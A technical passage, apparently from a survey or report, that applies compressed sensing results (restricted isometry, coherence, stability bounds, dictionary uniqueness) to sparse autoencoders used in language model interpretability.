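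The next step is a union bound, which adds up this chance over every group. There are about 10⁸²⁹ ways to choose 200 atoms from 1,048,576, so an event with probability 10⁻⁶⁸ should happen in an enormous number of them. Write the number of groups as exp(nκ), which makes κ about 0.467 here. The expected number of groups that reach λ falls below 1 where ψ(λ) + κ = 0, or

λ − (1 + ρ) ln λ = 1 + ρ − ρ ln ρ + 2κ

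With the medium numbers this is λ − 1.049 ln λ = 2.130, and its solution above 1 is 3.42. The smallest eigenvalue has a similar tail, which leads to

λ − (1 − ρ) ln λ = 1 − ρ − ρ ln ρ − 2(1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + 2κ

or λ − 0.951 ln λ = 2.128. Its solution below 1 is 0.121. As the matrix grows with its proportions fixed, the chance that any group has an eigenvalue noticeably outside the range from 0.121 to 3.42 vanishes exponentially.

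The same calculation for all three sizes gives:

| Reference size | Atoms in a group (2k) | Eigenvalues, typical group | Eigenvalues, all groups | Resulting bound on δ₂ₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | 0.46 to 1.75 | 0.079 to 3.86 | 2.86 |
| Medium | 200 | 0.61 to 1.49 | 0.121 to 3.42 | 2.42 |
| Large | 600 | 0.53 to 1.61 | 0.041 to 4.67 | 3.67 |

These bounds are all far above 0.707, but they don't prove that a random dictionary violates the condition, because the true δ₂ₖ could be smaller than its bound. A random dictionary does violate Candès's condition, because the largest eigenvalue of even a typical group exceeds 1 by 0.49 at the medium size and by more at the other two.

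A group of atoms that violates the weaker condition is also easy to find. For any direction at the medium size, the 200 atoms most nearly parallel to it, ignoring sign, have an average absolute cosine with it of about 0.062. Giving each atom a coefficient of 1/√200, with signs chosen so that their components along the direction add up, produces a code of length 1. Its reconstruction has squared length about 0.77 along the direction and 1.00 perpendicular to it, for a total of about 1.77, so δ₂₀₀ is at least 0.77. The condition therefore fails even though each atom's alignment with the direction is too small to notice on its own.

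### How many active features the conditions certify

The bound on the largest eigenvalue, which causes most of the trouble, depends partly on a convention. If every atom becomes shorter by the same factor, the codes become longer by that factor, and basis pursuit finds the same solution as before. Sarvotham and Baraniuk (2011), in *Deterministic Bounds for Restricted Isometry of Compressed Sensing Matrices*, show how to choose the factor that makes δ as small as possible. If R is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest over all groups, the best achievable value is

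δ = (R − 1) / (R + 1)

This lowers the bound on δ₂ₖ to 0.96, 0.93 and 0.98 at the three sizes, all still above 0.707. A δ₂ₖ of 0.707 corresponds to R = 5.83, and the ratios in the table are 49, 28 and 115.

Here too the bounds could be pessimistic. Blanchard and colleagues tested theirs by searching Gaussian matrices with 200 and 400 rows for extreme groups. The bound on the upper deviation was at most 1.83 times the largest value they found, and the bound on the lower deviation at most 1.32 times. If the same factors hold at the reference sizes, R is still at least about 8.5, 7 and 11. (Their matrices had at most about 20 columns per row, against 256 at the medium size, so this is an extrapolation.)

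Solving the equations for smaller groups shows where the conditions begin to hold. The coherence ceilings are included for comparison:

| Reference size | δ₂ₖ < 0.414 | δ₂ₖ < 0.707 | δ₂ₖ < 0.707, best scaling | Coherence, random dictionary | Coherence, best conceivable dictionary | Active features in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 40 |
| Medium | 4 | 11 | 27 | 4 | 32 | 100 |
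| Large | 7 | 19 | 44 | 5 | 45 | 300 |

For a random dictionary, restricted isometry reaches three to nine times further than coherence, using the sharp condition and the best scaling. Candès's condition, the most often quoted, certifies recovery of fewer than ten active features. Even the best of these results covers only between a seventh and about a quarter of the active features in use. It certifies less than half as many features as coherence could for an ideal dictionary at the small size, and one fewer at the large size, although it applies to dictionaries that are easy to make. Scaling as n/log(N/n) rather than √n is an advantage, but the constant cancels most of it at these dimensions.

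Cai and Zhang's theorem covers groups of tk atoms for any t of at least 4/3, with the limit √((t − 1)/t), so t can also be tuned. Taking t = 3 relaxes the limit to 0.816, but larger groups must then meet it. With the best scaling, this raises the medium ceiling from 27 to 31.

The number of dimensions required shows how large the constant is. For k = 100 and the medium dictionary, the sharp condition with the best scaling requires n to be about 13,500, or 15 times k ln(N/k). Without rescaling, it requires about 29,800. Candès's condition requires about 78,200, roughly twice what coherence would require for an ideal dictionary.

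Bah and Tanner show that when N is vastly larger than n, γ k ln(N/n) dimensions are sufficient, with γ = 37 for basis pursuit. For three algorithms that build or correct the set of active features step by step, γ is 96 (iterative hard thresholding), 279 (subspace pursuit) and 424 (CoSaMP). At the medium size, these formulas would guarantee recovery of 19 active features with basis pursuit and one with CoSaMP.

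Even those numbers are too high. The number of groups depends on ln(N/k), which equals ln(N/n) + ln(n/k), and the limiting formula drops the second term. At the medium size, that term is 3.7, compared with 5.5 for the first. Blanchard and colleagues used Foucart and Lai's condition for basis pursuit, which requires R to be below about 2.66. Solving the full equations with that condition gives 7 active features.

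All of this concerns Gaussian dictionaries, and a better-designed one might do better. A short averaging argument limits how much. The squared distances of a group's eigenvalues from 1 add up to the sum of its squared cosines. The Welch argument puts a floor under the average squared cosine in any dictionary, so some group of s atoms must have

δₛ ≥ √( (s − 1)(N − n) / (n(N − 1)) )

For groups of 2k atoms, this comes to 0.29, 0.22 and 0.27 at the three sizes. All three values are below both limits, so the restricted isometry conditions, unlike the coherence condition, have not been shown to be impossible here. Sarvotham and Baraniuk found that Gaussian matrices are far from optimal for pairs of atoms, but for groups of 200, nobody has constructed a dictionary known to do better than a Gaussian one.

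### Telling codes apart needs only the lower constant

The constant δ is the larger of two deviations, and these have different consequences. Blanchard and colleagues separate them. Their lower constant L and upper constant U are the smallest numbers for which

(1 − L)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + U)‖x‖²

holds for every code with at most s nonzero entries. If L is below 1 for groups of 2k atoms, no two k-sparse codes decode to the same activation, however large U is. Blanchard and colleagues point out that authors often state the requirement incorrectly, as δ₂ₖ < 1.

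Suppose 200 atoms all have cosine 0.05 with one another. The matrix of their inner products has one eigenvalue of 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, and all the others are 0.95. So U is 9.95, and the group violates every condition on δ. But L is only 0.05, so decoding preserves at least 95% of the squared distance between any two codes on these atoms, which makes the codes hard to confuse. A large U means many atoms share a component in the same direction. This makes some reconstructions long, but it does not bring the reconstructions of different codes closer together.

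At the medium size, L is at most 0.88 for a random dictionary, so every 100-sparse code is unique. The condition for basis pursuit still fails by a wide margin, with a bound of 2.42 on δ₂₀₀. The other sizes are similar, with L at most 0.92 at the small size and 0.96 at the large size.

General position already guaranteed uniqueness at these sparsities, but restricted isometry also gives a margin. At the medium size, two 100-sparse codes at distance 1 must decode to points at least √0.121 = 0.35 apart. This minimum is 0.28 at the small size and 0.20 at the large one. For random dictionaries, this supplies the constant missing from Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten's stability result. Determining whether the margin is useful at the errors of real SAEs requires a separate calculation.

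The theorems about basis pursuit also need U because they must rule out more alternatives. Uniqueness only requires that no other k-sparse code reproduces the activation, whereas basis pursuit chooses among all codes that reproduce it, including those that spread tiny coefficients over thousands of atoms. If many atoms point in similar directions, these tiny coefficients can add up to a substantial vector and imitate the effect of a few large ones. The proofs use U to limit this effect. When the condition fails, the sparse code may still be the only k-sparse code that reproduces the activation, but the theorem no longer guarantees that basis pursuit will find it.

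### Restricted isometry against other proofs

Some of the shortfall comes from the method of proof. Blanchard and colleagues compared three ways of proving the same statement, that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code exactly when the dictionary is Gaussian. In the most favourable case for each method, the required dimension is:

| Method | Dimensions required |
|---|---|
| Polytope geometry (Donoho) | at least 5.9k |
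| Geometric functional analysis (Rudelson and Vershynin) | at least 56k |
| Restricted isometry (Foucart and Lai's condition) | at least 317k |

The polytope method takes the atoms and their negatives as the corners of a polytope. Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if and only if any k corners, no two of them opposite, span a face of the polytope. Restricted isometry replaces this with a condition on lengths that is sufficient but much stronger than necessary.

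The SAEs at the reference sizes have 19, 41 and 27 dimensions per active feature. That is too few for either of the weaker methods, even in their most favourable case. It is more than the 5.9 that the polytope method requires when a dictionary has only slightly more atoms than dimensions, but that requirement rises as atoms are added, so the polytope guarantee may not apply to these SAEs.

Better estimates of the eigenvalues would not close the gap. When Blanchard and colleagues replaced their eigenvalue bounds with the most extreme values they could find by search, the range of k that the restricted isometry condition covers grew by a factor of at most 2.5. At the medium size, that factor would raise the number of active features that Foucart and Lai's condition covers from 7 to at most 17.

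Restricted isometry remains popular because the same constants give guarantees for many algorithms and cover noise with little extra work. The comparison above applies only to exact activations. Blanchard and colleagues mention a later polytope analysis, by Xu and Hassibi, that also allows for noise and covers a substantially larger range than restricted isometry.

### Why nobody can check a given dictionary

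A trained SAE's dictionary is not a Gaussian matrix, so the calculation for random dictionaries does not show whether that dictionary meets the conditions. Computing δ₂ₖ would mean finding the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix for every group of 2k atoms. At the medium size, where k = 100, there are about 10⁸²⁹ such groups. A machine that had tested 10¹⁸ groups a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶.

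There is strong evidence that no efficient general algorithm can avoid the enumeration. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that computing the restricted isometry constant is NP-hard, and so is certifying that a given matrix satisfies the property with a given constant between 0 and 1. They start from the spark, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. They turn any network of points and links into a matrix that has a minimal dependent set of a certain size exactly when the network contains a clique of a given size, meaning a set of points that are all linked to one another. Finding such a clique is a standard hard problem, so finding the spark is at least as hard, and the result for restricted isometry follows. They also show that computing the constant is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm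 can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the true constant in time polynomial in both the size of the matrix and 1/ε.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so a particular dictionary could be easier. Some algorithms bound δ for a specific matrix, but Bah and Tanner note that the theory behind the best of them reached only k of order √n, the same order as coherence.

Showing that a dictionary fails is far easier than showing that it passes, because one bad group of atoms is enough. Since δ₂ equals the coherence and δ cannot decrease as groups get larger, a single pair with a cosine of 0.42 violates Candès's condition for every k, and a pair at 0.71 violates the sharp one. Rescaling doesn't help, because the two eigenvalues of a pair already lie equally far from 1. Restricted isometry therefore has the same main weakness as coherence, since a single near-duplicate among a million atoms removes the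 guarantee for every code. But it allows more loose clusters, such as the atom with three neighbours at cosine 0.4 that failed the Babel test. If those neighbours are perpendicular to one another, the group's eigenvalues range from 0.31 to 1.69, which is just inside the sharp limit.

### How SAE papers use the property

Shi and colleagues caution in their survey that applying a recovery guarantee to a trained network requires checking the property the guarantee depends on. Recent papers usually rely on the result for random matrices instead. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) requires restricted isometry for features to be recoverable, and cites Gaussian matrices with on the order of k ln(N/k) rows, without giving a constant. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) likewise uses compressed sensing to support the claim that nonlinear decoding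 needs a dimension only linear in k.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that for a million concepts (N) with 100 active at once (k), nonlinear recovery needs only about 920 dimensions, well below the 4,096 of a typical model. This is k ln(N/k) with the hidden constant set to 1. They name restricted isometry at order 2k as the property that makes codes unique, but the sharp condition on that property needs about 13,500 dimensions for a Gaussian dictionary of this size, even with the best scaling. Their conclusion that 4,096 dimensions are enough may still be right for most codes, but the support for it comes from their simulations, not from restricted isometry. In those simulations, which used random codes, recovery began to work at a constant of about 2, which would put the requirement near 1,850 dimensions.

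*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) is more explicit about the gap. In an expander SAE, each atom has only d nonzero entries, in positions fixed at random before training. Mendoza-Smith proves that k-sparse codes are unique if every group of up to 2k atoms covers enough different positions and each atom spreads its weight evenly enough over its own positions. He notes that certifying either this property or restricted isometry is NP-hard, and presents the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a certificate for the trained SAEs.

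Counting can at least show where this theorem does not apply. If each atom has d nonzero entries, any 2k atoms have 2kd in total, and the theorem requires these to cover more than half that many distinct positions, or more than kd. In the paper's main experiment, on Pythia-70M, the activation has 512 positions and k is 64, so the theorem can apply only if each atom has at most seven nonzero entries.

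## How large do the error constants become near the threshold and at real reconstruction errors?

Because an SAE's code leaves a residual, a useful stability theorem has to limit the distance between codes that fit an activation only approximately.

Let x and x′ be two k-sparse codes whose reconstructions both lie within ε of the activation h. By the triangle inequality, the two reconstructions lie within 2ε of each other:

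‖A(x − x′)‖ ≤ 2ε

The difference x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so decoding leaves it at least √(1 − δ₂ₖ) times as long. Dividing gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

We call this the basic bound. Its numerator depends only on how well the codes reconstruct the activation, and its denominator only on the dictionary. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten prove their stability theorem with the same argument, using the smallest singular value over all groups of 2k atoms in place of √(1 − δ₂ₖ). They point out that the argument works for a code from any algorithm, or even a guess. It therefore applies to the output of an SAE's encoder if someone has measured the residual.

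### How the constants grow

Coherence gives the easiest estimate of the denominator. In a group of 2k atoms, no eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products can fall below 1 − μ(2k − 1), so

‖x − x′‖² ≤ 4ε² / (1 − μ(2k − 1))

Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov proved this for the sparsest code that fits a noisy activation to within ε. They also studied the noisy form of basis pursuit, which takes all the codes within ε of the activation and picks one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Weaver and Saito (2019), in *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ1/ℓ0-Equivalence in Classification Problems*, restate that result. If k is at most (1 + 1/μ)/4, the squared error is at most

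4ε² / (1 − μ(4k − 1))

This is the bound for the sparsest code, but with k replaced by 2k, so it stops applying at about half as many active features.

The table evaluates both for the best conceivable dictionary of the medium size, which has n = 4,096 and a coherence of 0.0156.

| Active features k | Squared-error factor, sparsest code | Stability constant (its square root) | Squared-error factor, basis pursuit |
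|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 228 |
| 30 | 50 | 7.1 | no guarantee |
| 31 | 82 | 9.1 | no guarantee |
| 32 | 228 | 15 | no guarantee |
| 33 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The error constant barely doubles over the first 16 features, then grows thirtyfold over the next 16. Just below the uniqueness threshold, it is already too large for the bound to be of much practical use at any realistic residual.

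The constants also depend on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues analyse the penalised form of the problem, which minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of absolute coefficients. This objective is close to the training loss of a ReLU SAE. Their theorem holds up to the full coherence threshold, but its constants are much larger. For 16 active features and the same ideal dictionary, with the penalty weight set equal to the noise level, the stability constant is 89, compared with 2.8 for the sparsest code.

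Restricted isometry leads to constants of the same shape. Candès's *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* covers noisy activations under the condition δ₂ₖ < 0.414. For a code that is exactly k-sparse, the error of noisy basis pursuit is at most

4√(1 + δ₂ₖ) / (1 − (1 + √2)δ₂ₖ) × ε

The sharper theorem of Cai and Zhang, which needs only δ₂ₖ < 0.707, gives

2√(2(1 + δ₂ₖ)) / (1 − √2 δ₂ₖ) × ε

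| δ₂ₖ | Basic bound | Cai and Zhang | Candès |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 138 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 24 | no guarantee |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 367 | no guarantee |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Every column starts at 2 or more, because even a perfect dictionary leaves the two errors to add up. (The basic bound compares two k-sparse codes, while the other two columns bound the distance from the true code to the output of one algorithm.)

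### When a diverging constant means real ambiguity

A basic error constant diverges when the Gram matrix of some group of 2k atoms has an eigenvalue close to zero. The matching eigenvector gives the coefficients of a combination of atoms that nearly cancels, so adding a large multiple of that eigenvector to a code changes the code greatly but barely changes the reconstruction. If the bound had the true eigenvalue in its denominator, the divergence would reflect a real ambiguity. Most theorems instead use an estimate of the eigenvalue, which can reach zero while the eigenvalue is still well above zero.

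The coherence bound for the sparsest code cannot be improved if only μ is known about the dictionary. The earlier simplex example shows this when its 2k vectors have pairwise cosines of −μ instead of −1/(2k − 1), so that the two codes decode to different points. Both codes then reconstruct the activation halfway between those points with the same error, and the distance between the codes equals the bound. With k = 32 and μ = 0.0156, each code leaves only 1.7% of the activation's squared length unexplained, although the two codes share no active features.

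Few groups of atoms look like this. In a Gaussian dictionary of the medium size, every group of 200 atoms has eigenvalues of at least 0.121, so the basic bound's constant is at most 5.7 at k = 100. The coherence bound for the same dictionary stops applying at five active features, so the divergence there comes from the coherence estimate, not the dictionary. Weaver and Saito, who use these theorems to study an image classification method, note that researchers generally consider the coherence bounds fairly loose.

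For basis pursuit, two of the divergences are artefacts of the proofs. The constant in Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov's theorem diverges before the full coherence threshold, but later proofs reach that threshold. Candès's constant diverges near δ₂ₖ = 0.414, but at δ₂ₖ = 0.4 Cai and Zhang bound the same algorithm's error with a constant of 7.7, compared with 138 for Candès.

The divergence at 0.707 reflects a real failure of basis pursuit. In Cai and Zhang's counterexamples just past that value, the output of noisy basis pursuit does not approach the true code as the noise shrinks to zero, whatever constraint it uses. The basic bound still has a constant of only 3.7 for those dictionaries, so the failure comes from the algorithm rather than the codes.

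The basic bound is the most relevant of these results for SAEs because it has the weakest requirements and the smallest constants, and it does not assume that the code came from an optimisation that no SAE performs.

### The floor set by reconstruction error

Dividing these bounds by the length of the activation makes them comparable with trivial answers. If u is the unexplained fraction, ε becomes √u, and the basic bound with a perfect dictionary (δ₂ₖ = 0) is 2√u. The last column of the table uses the worst group in a Gaussian dictionary of the same size.

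| Reference size | u | Basic bound, perfect isometry | Cai and Zhang, perfect isometry | Candès, perfect isometry | Basic bound, Gaussian dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.17 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 2.9 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.79 | 2.6 |
| Large | 0.35 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.37 | 5.8 |

At all three sizes, both basis pursuit theorems give error bounds above 1, which is the error of the zero code. The table assumes a perfect dictionary, so reconstruction error alone makes these bounds vacuous.

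The basic bound and both coherence bounds reach 1 when the unexplained fraction of variance is 1/4, Cai and Zhang's when it is 1/8, and Candès's when it is 1/16. An SAE would therefore have to explain more than 93.75% of the variance for Candès's bound to be informative about its codes. Among the published SAEs tabulated earlier, only the one on Qwen-2.5-7B does.

That exception disappears if we remove the dominant direction from both the activations and the atoms, then apply the theorem to what remains. The basic bound rises from 0.04 to 1.15. When Delisle and Tan let the dominant direction bypass the SAE, the error in the remaining directions fell by 33.9%, which lowers the bound to about 0.93. In the other models they tested, the bypass reduced the error by less than 5%.

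The Gaussian column gives the error bound, which has to be calculated separately from uniqueness at these sparsities. The bound exceeds 1.41 at every size, so it allows two codes that share no active features. The unexplained fraction would have to be below about 4% at the small size, 6% at the medium size and 2% at the large size to rule out such pairs. It would have to be below half these values for the bound to beat the zero code.

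These figures may be too pessimistic, because the factor 2 assumes that the true code leaves a residual as large as the SAE's. If some k-sparse code reproduced the activation exactly, only the SAE's error would count, and every bound that adds the two errors would halve. The Gaussian column would fall to 1.5, 1.3 and 2.9, all still larger than the zero code's error.

Near-perfect dictionaries do better at the first two sizes. The basic bound stays below 1 as long as δ₂ₖ is below 1 − 4u, which is 0.32 at the small size and 0.20 at the medium size. Applying the same requirement to the coherence bound shows how many active features an ideal dictionary could have before its guarantee became empty:

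| Reference size | Uniqueness of exact codes | Bound below 1.41 | Bound below 1 | Active features in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Medium | 32 | 19 | 6 | 100 |
| Large | 45 | 14 | none | 300 |

For the best possible medium-size dictionary, realistic reconstruction error lowers the maximum number of active features from 32 to 19 or 6, depending on what the bound is required to guarantee. The large size is affected most because its published error may be as high as 0.35.

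Interpretability researchers often care more about which features are active than about exact coefficients, and Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov have a theorem about that too. As Weaver and Saito restate it, if μk is below 1/2, noisy basis pursuit activates no atom that is absent from the true code. It has to run with an exaggerated error tolerance, which is the noise level multiplied by

√k × √(1 − μk) / (1 − 2μk)

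For the ideal medium dictionary with 16 active features, the multiplier is 6.9. The noise is 0.45 times the length of the activation, so the tolerance is about three times that length. The zero code is within this tolerance and has the smallest possible sum of coefficients, so basis pursuit returns it. The result contains no false features only because it contains no active features. Basis pursuit already returns the zero code at five active features.

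Training an SAE to use more features lowers its error, but slowly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for SAEs with 8,192 atoms on captions from the COCO image collection. For Gemma 3 1B, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the residual from 0.28 to 0.20. The floor of the basic bound then falls from 1.05 to 0.90 if these residuals are unexplained fractions, or from 0.55 to 0.40 if they are relative errors. Raising k also makes the groups of atoms in the bound's denominator four times as large, so their smallest eigenvalue cannot rise.

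Conversely, a method that reconstructs less can still improve the bound, because the bound depends on the ratio of the error to the smallest stretching factor. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable part of the activations of Pythia-1.4B before training an SAE on the rest. The resulting SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the original variance, less than ordinary SAEs did, but their atoms were less similar to one another on average. They also preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once. Average similarity does not determine the smallest stretching factor, so these results leave open whether the bound improved.

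### Ambiguity without any overlap

Some of the ambiguity at these error levels does not depend on the dictionary's geometry. Suppose all the atoms are perpendicular, and an activation is the sum of 125 of them with equal coefficients. Any 100 of these explain exactly 80% of its squared length, so two codes can differ in 25 of their 100 active features and still have the same reconstruction error.

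The same construction works at the other reference sizes. At the small size, the two codes can differ in 8 of 40 features. At the large size, if an activation is made of 461 equal features, two codes can differ in 161 of 300 features while each explains 65% of the activation.

Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but near-ties can cause the same problem if the encoder is slightly inaccurate. In this example, the features missing from a code are real features of the activation that the sparsity limit excluded. A monitor built to treat a feature missing from the code as absent from the activation would be wrong, and making the atoms more nearly orthogonal would not help.

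The basic bound is also somewhat pessimistic when the atoms are exactly perpendicular. If both codes use the best coefficients for their chosen atoms, they differ by at most √(2u) times the length of the activation, rather than 2√u. At the large size, this lowers the bound from 1.18 to 0.84 times that length. Two codes can differ by the larger amount only if their coefficients are badly chosen, for example if both have the same active features but the coefficients are too large in one code and too small in the other.

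### What the residual is made of

In the theorems, e is noise, and the calculations above used the length of an SAE's residual as its size. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the residual contains.

The main study, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), examined released SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Dark matter" is its name for the variance that SAEs fail to explain. Engels et al. fitted a linear map from the activation to the residual on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested it on the rest. If the residual were noise unrelated to the activation, the map would predict nothing. The map's R², the share of variance it predicts, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs. A linear probe for the squared length of the residual had a higher R², between 0.70 and 0.95.

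Their explanation is that much of the residual consists of ordinary features that the SAE has not learned. If features are nearly perpendicular, a linear map can read off the missing ones, and a linear probe can predict the squared length of their sum. The prediction is exact when the features are perpendicular, each is either off or on at a fixed strength, and the probe vector is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength.

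Engels and colleagues write the residual as a sum of three parts:

residual = absent features + dense component + introduced error

The absent features are directions that have no atom in the dictionary. The dense component is the part of the activation that has no sparse description, such as Gaussian noise. The introduced error is the difference between the SAE's reconstruction of the features it has learned and those features' true contribution. It arises from wrong coefficients and inaccurate atoms.

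They hypothesise that the linearly predictable part of the residual consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and that the rest is mostly introduced error. Several experiments support this distinction. An SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. When they added known amounts of noise to synthetic activations built from an SAE's own reconstructions, their estimates of the dense component and the introduced error correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90 respectively. With synthetic activations built from random vectors, however, the method gave misleading estimates even without noise. Its success therefore depends on structure that real features may not share with SAE atoms.

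Shi and colleagues caution that the reported R² is an average over the entries of the vector, which is not the same as the share of the residual's total variance. They also caution that the part a linear map fails to predict may contain more than nonlinear structure.

Poor encoding seems to explain little of the residual. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that searches for a better code using the same dictionary and number of active features. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, and the linearly unpredictable part hardly changed. A greedy search may miss the best code, but any much better code would have to be hard to find.

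Larger dictionaries help more, up to a point. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the rest stays roughly constant at a given sparsity. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active features, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

u = 0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

This predicts an unexplained fraction of 0.31 for 16,384 atoms and 0.22 for a million. At the limit of 0.186 for an infinite dictionary, the floor would be 0.86 for the basic bound and 1.7 for Candès's bound. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit is an extrapolation. If it holds, widening the dictionary at this sparsity will never make Candès's bound informative, even with perfect isometry.

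A control experiment by Gao and colleagues, recounted by Shi and colleagues, suggests why there might be a limit to how far larger dictionaries can reduce reconstruction error. On Gaussian data with no sparse structure, the error hardly fell as the dictionary grew, with a scaling exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations of GPT-2 small. If real activations have a dense component, larger dictionaries would hardly reduce the error from that component either. Curved features could also limit the improvement, because a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate them piece by piece.

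Training on a narrower range of text also reduces the learnable part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the tests of Engels and colleagues to SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller and less linearly predictable residuals than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The general SAEs had left out linear structure that a dictionary could have represented.

### Adversarial, random and structured residuals

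None of these findings invalidates a worst-case theorem, but they affect how pessimistic it is.

An adversarial residual points along the combination of atoms that decoding shrinks most. For a Gaussian dictionary of the medium size, such a residual could change the code by nearly three times its own length. The bounds have to cover this case even if nothing in a language model would produce it.

Isotropic random noise is far milder because, on average, only a share k/n of its squared length lies in the space spanned by any k atoms chosen in advance. That share is 5% at the small size, 2% at the medium size and 4% at the large size. The rest of the noise cannot affect the coefficients of those atoms. Finding the right atoms among N candidates is harder, and a guarantee that covers every sparse code must account for that difficulty.

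Cai and Zhang give such a guarantee for Gaussian noise. It uses the Dantzig selector, a relative of basis pursuit that limits the inner product of the residual with every atom. With perfect isometry and the most favourable setting in their statement, the error is at most about

6.5 σ √(k ln N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. Choosing σ to match the published residuals gives 1.8, 1.7 and 3.1 at the three sizes, so this guarantee is vacuous as well. Random noise helps much less than the k/n calculation suggests, because the constant and the factor ln N use up the gain.

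SAE residuals do not resemble isotropic noise. Engels and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee in which replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed a model's predictions more than a random change of the same length. Heimersheim, Mendel and Lee later found no such gap when the random change pointed along the difference between two activations. This suggests that the residual lies mainly in directions along which activations vary. The atoms must also point in those directions, so the residual probably disturbs the coefficients more than isotropic noise would.

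Features missing from the dictionary can cause nearly worst-case errors in the code, even when no adversary chooses the residual. In the earlier example in the plane, the activation halfway between "French" and "Canadian law" had two equally good codes, and the distance between them was within 7% of the bound. Suppose that activation is itself a feature, perhaps "Quebec", with no atom in the dictionary. The residual then points from one candidate atom towards the other every time the feature is active. Independent noise would average out over thousands of examples, but an annotator who checks that many will see the same substitution in all of them.

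If the omitted features do have atoms, and the code merely leaves them inactive, there is a gentler way to count them. Cai and Zhang's theorem also covers codes with more than k nonzero entries. With perfect isometry and no other noise, its bound is 2/√k times the sum of the absolute values of the entries beyond the k largest. If m omitted features of equal strength account for the unexplained fraction u, this comes to

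2√(mu / k)

That is smaller than the corresponding noise bound whenever m is below 2k, and it stays below 1 as long as m is below k/(4u), which is 125 omitted features at the medium size. However, the theorem then describes the fuller code that basis pursuit would find, and the SAE's k-sparse code still omits those features. The improvement also doesn't apply to absent features, which have no atoms for any code to activate.

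The introduced error gives a more direct check because it is the decoded error in the SAE's code, plus any inaccuracy in the atoms. For one SAE with 16,384 atoms on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the residual were about equal in length. The total unexplained fraction on the fitted curve is 0.31, so each part accounts for about 0.155. If the unpredictable part is all introduced error, its length is √0.155 = 0.39 times the activation's. The triangle inequality at the start of the basic bound allows up to 1.11 times.

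This estimate makes the SAE look about three times better than the bound assumes, but it measures the code's error only after decoding. When atoms nearly cancel, a large error in the code produces a small error in the reconstruction. A stability constant is meant to cover this case, and ruling it out requires knowing the smallest eigenvalues for the groups of atoms that the SAE uses.

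## What do the theorems about learned or inexact dictionaries require?

The bounds so far compare codes written in one known dictionary. The atoms an SAE learns may differ from the model's true features or from the atoms learned in another training run. A guarantee about its codes therefore first requires a guarantee about its dictionary.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove a theorem that applies to dictionaries learned by any algorithm. Suppose a true dictionary A produces a set of activations from k-sparse codes, and a second dictionary B, with its own k-sparse codes, reproduces each activation to within ε. If the data are rich enough and ε is small enough, then after reordering and rescaling, every atom of B lies within C₁ε of the matching atom of A.

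### From shared subspaces to single atoms

A code's support is the set of atoms it uses. Activations whose codes share a support of k atoms span a k-dimensional subspace, and the proof recovers these subspaces before recovering any atom.

B has only C(N,k) possible supports, the number of ways to pick k atoms out of N. So if more than (k − 1)·C(N,k) activations share a support in A, at least k of them must also share a support in B. If those k activations are linearly independent, they span the same subspace as their k atoms in A, so the k atoms in their shared support in B span nearly that subspace too.

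Intersecting subspaces then isolates the atoms. For example, suppose nine atoms form a 3 × 3 grid whose rows and columns are the supports, so k = 3. The subspaces of the middle row and middle column meet in a single line, the direction of the central atom. The matching subspaces of B must meet near the same line.

The theorem needs a collection of supports for which this works for every atom. Garfinkle and Hillar call such a collection a hypergraph and require it to be r-regular, meaning that every atom belongs to exactly r supports. They also require the singleton intersection property, meaning that the supports containing an atom have only that atom in common. The grid is 2-regular. Another example arranges all N atoms in a ring and takes every set of k consecutive atoms as a support, so r = k.

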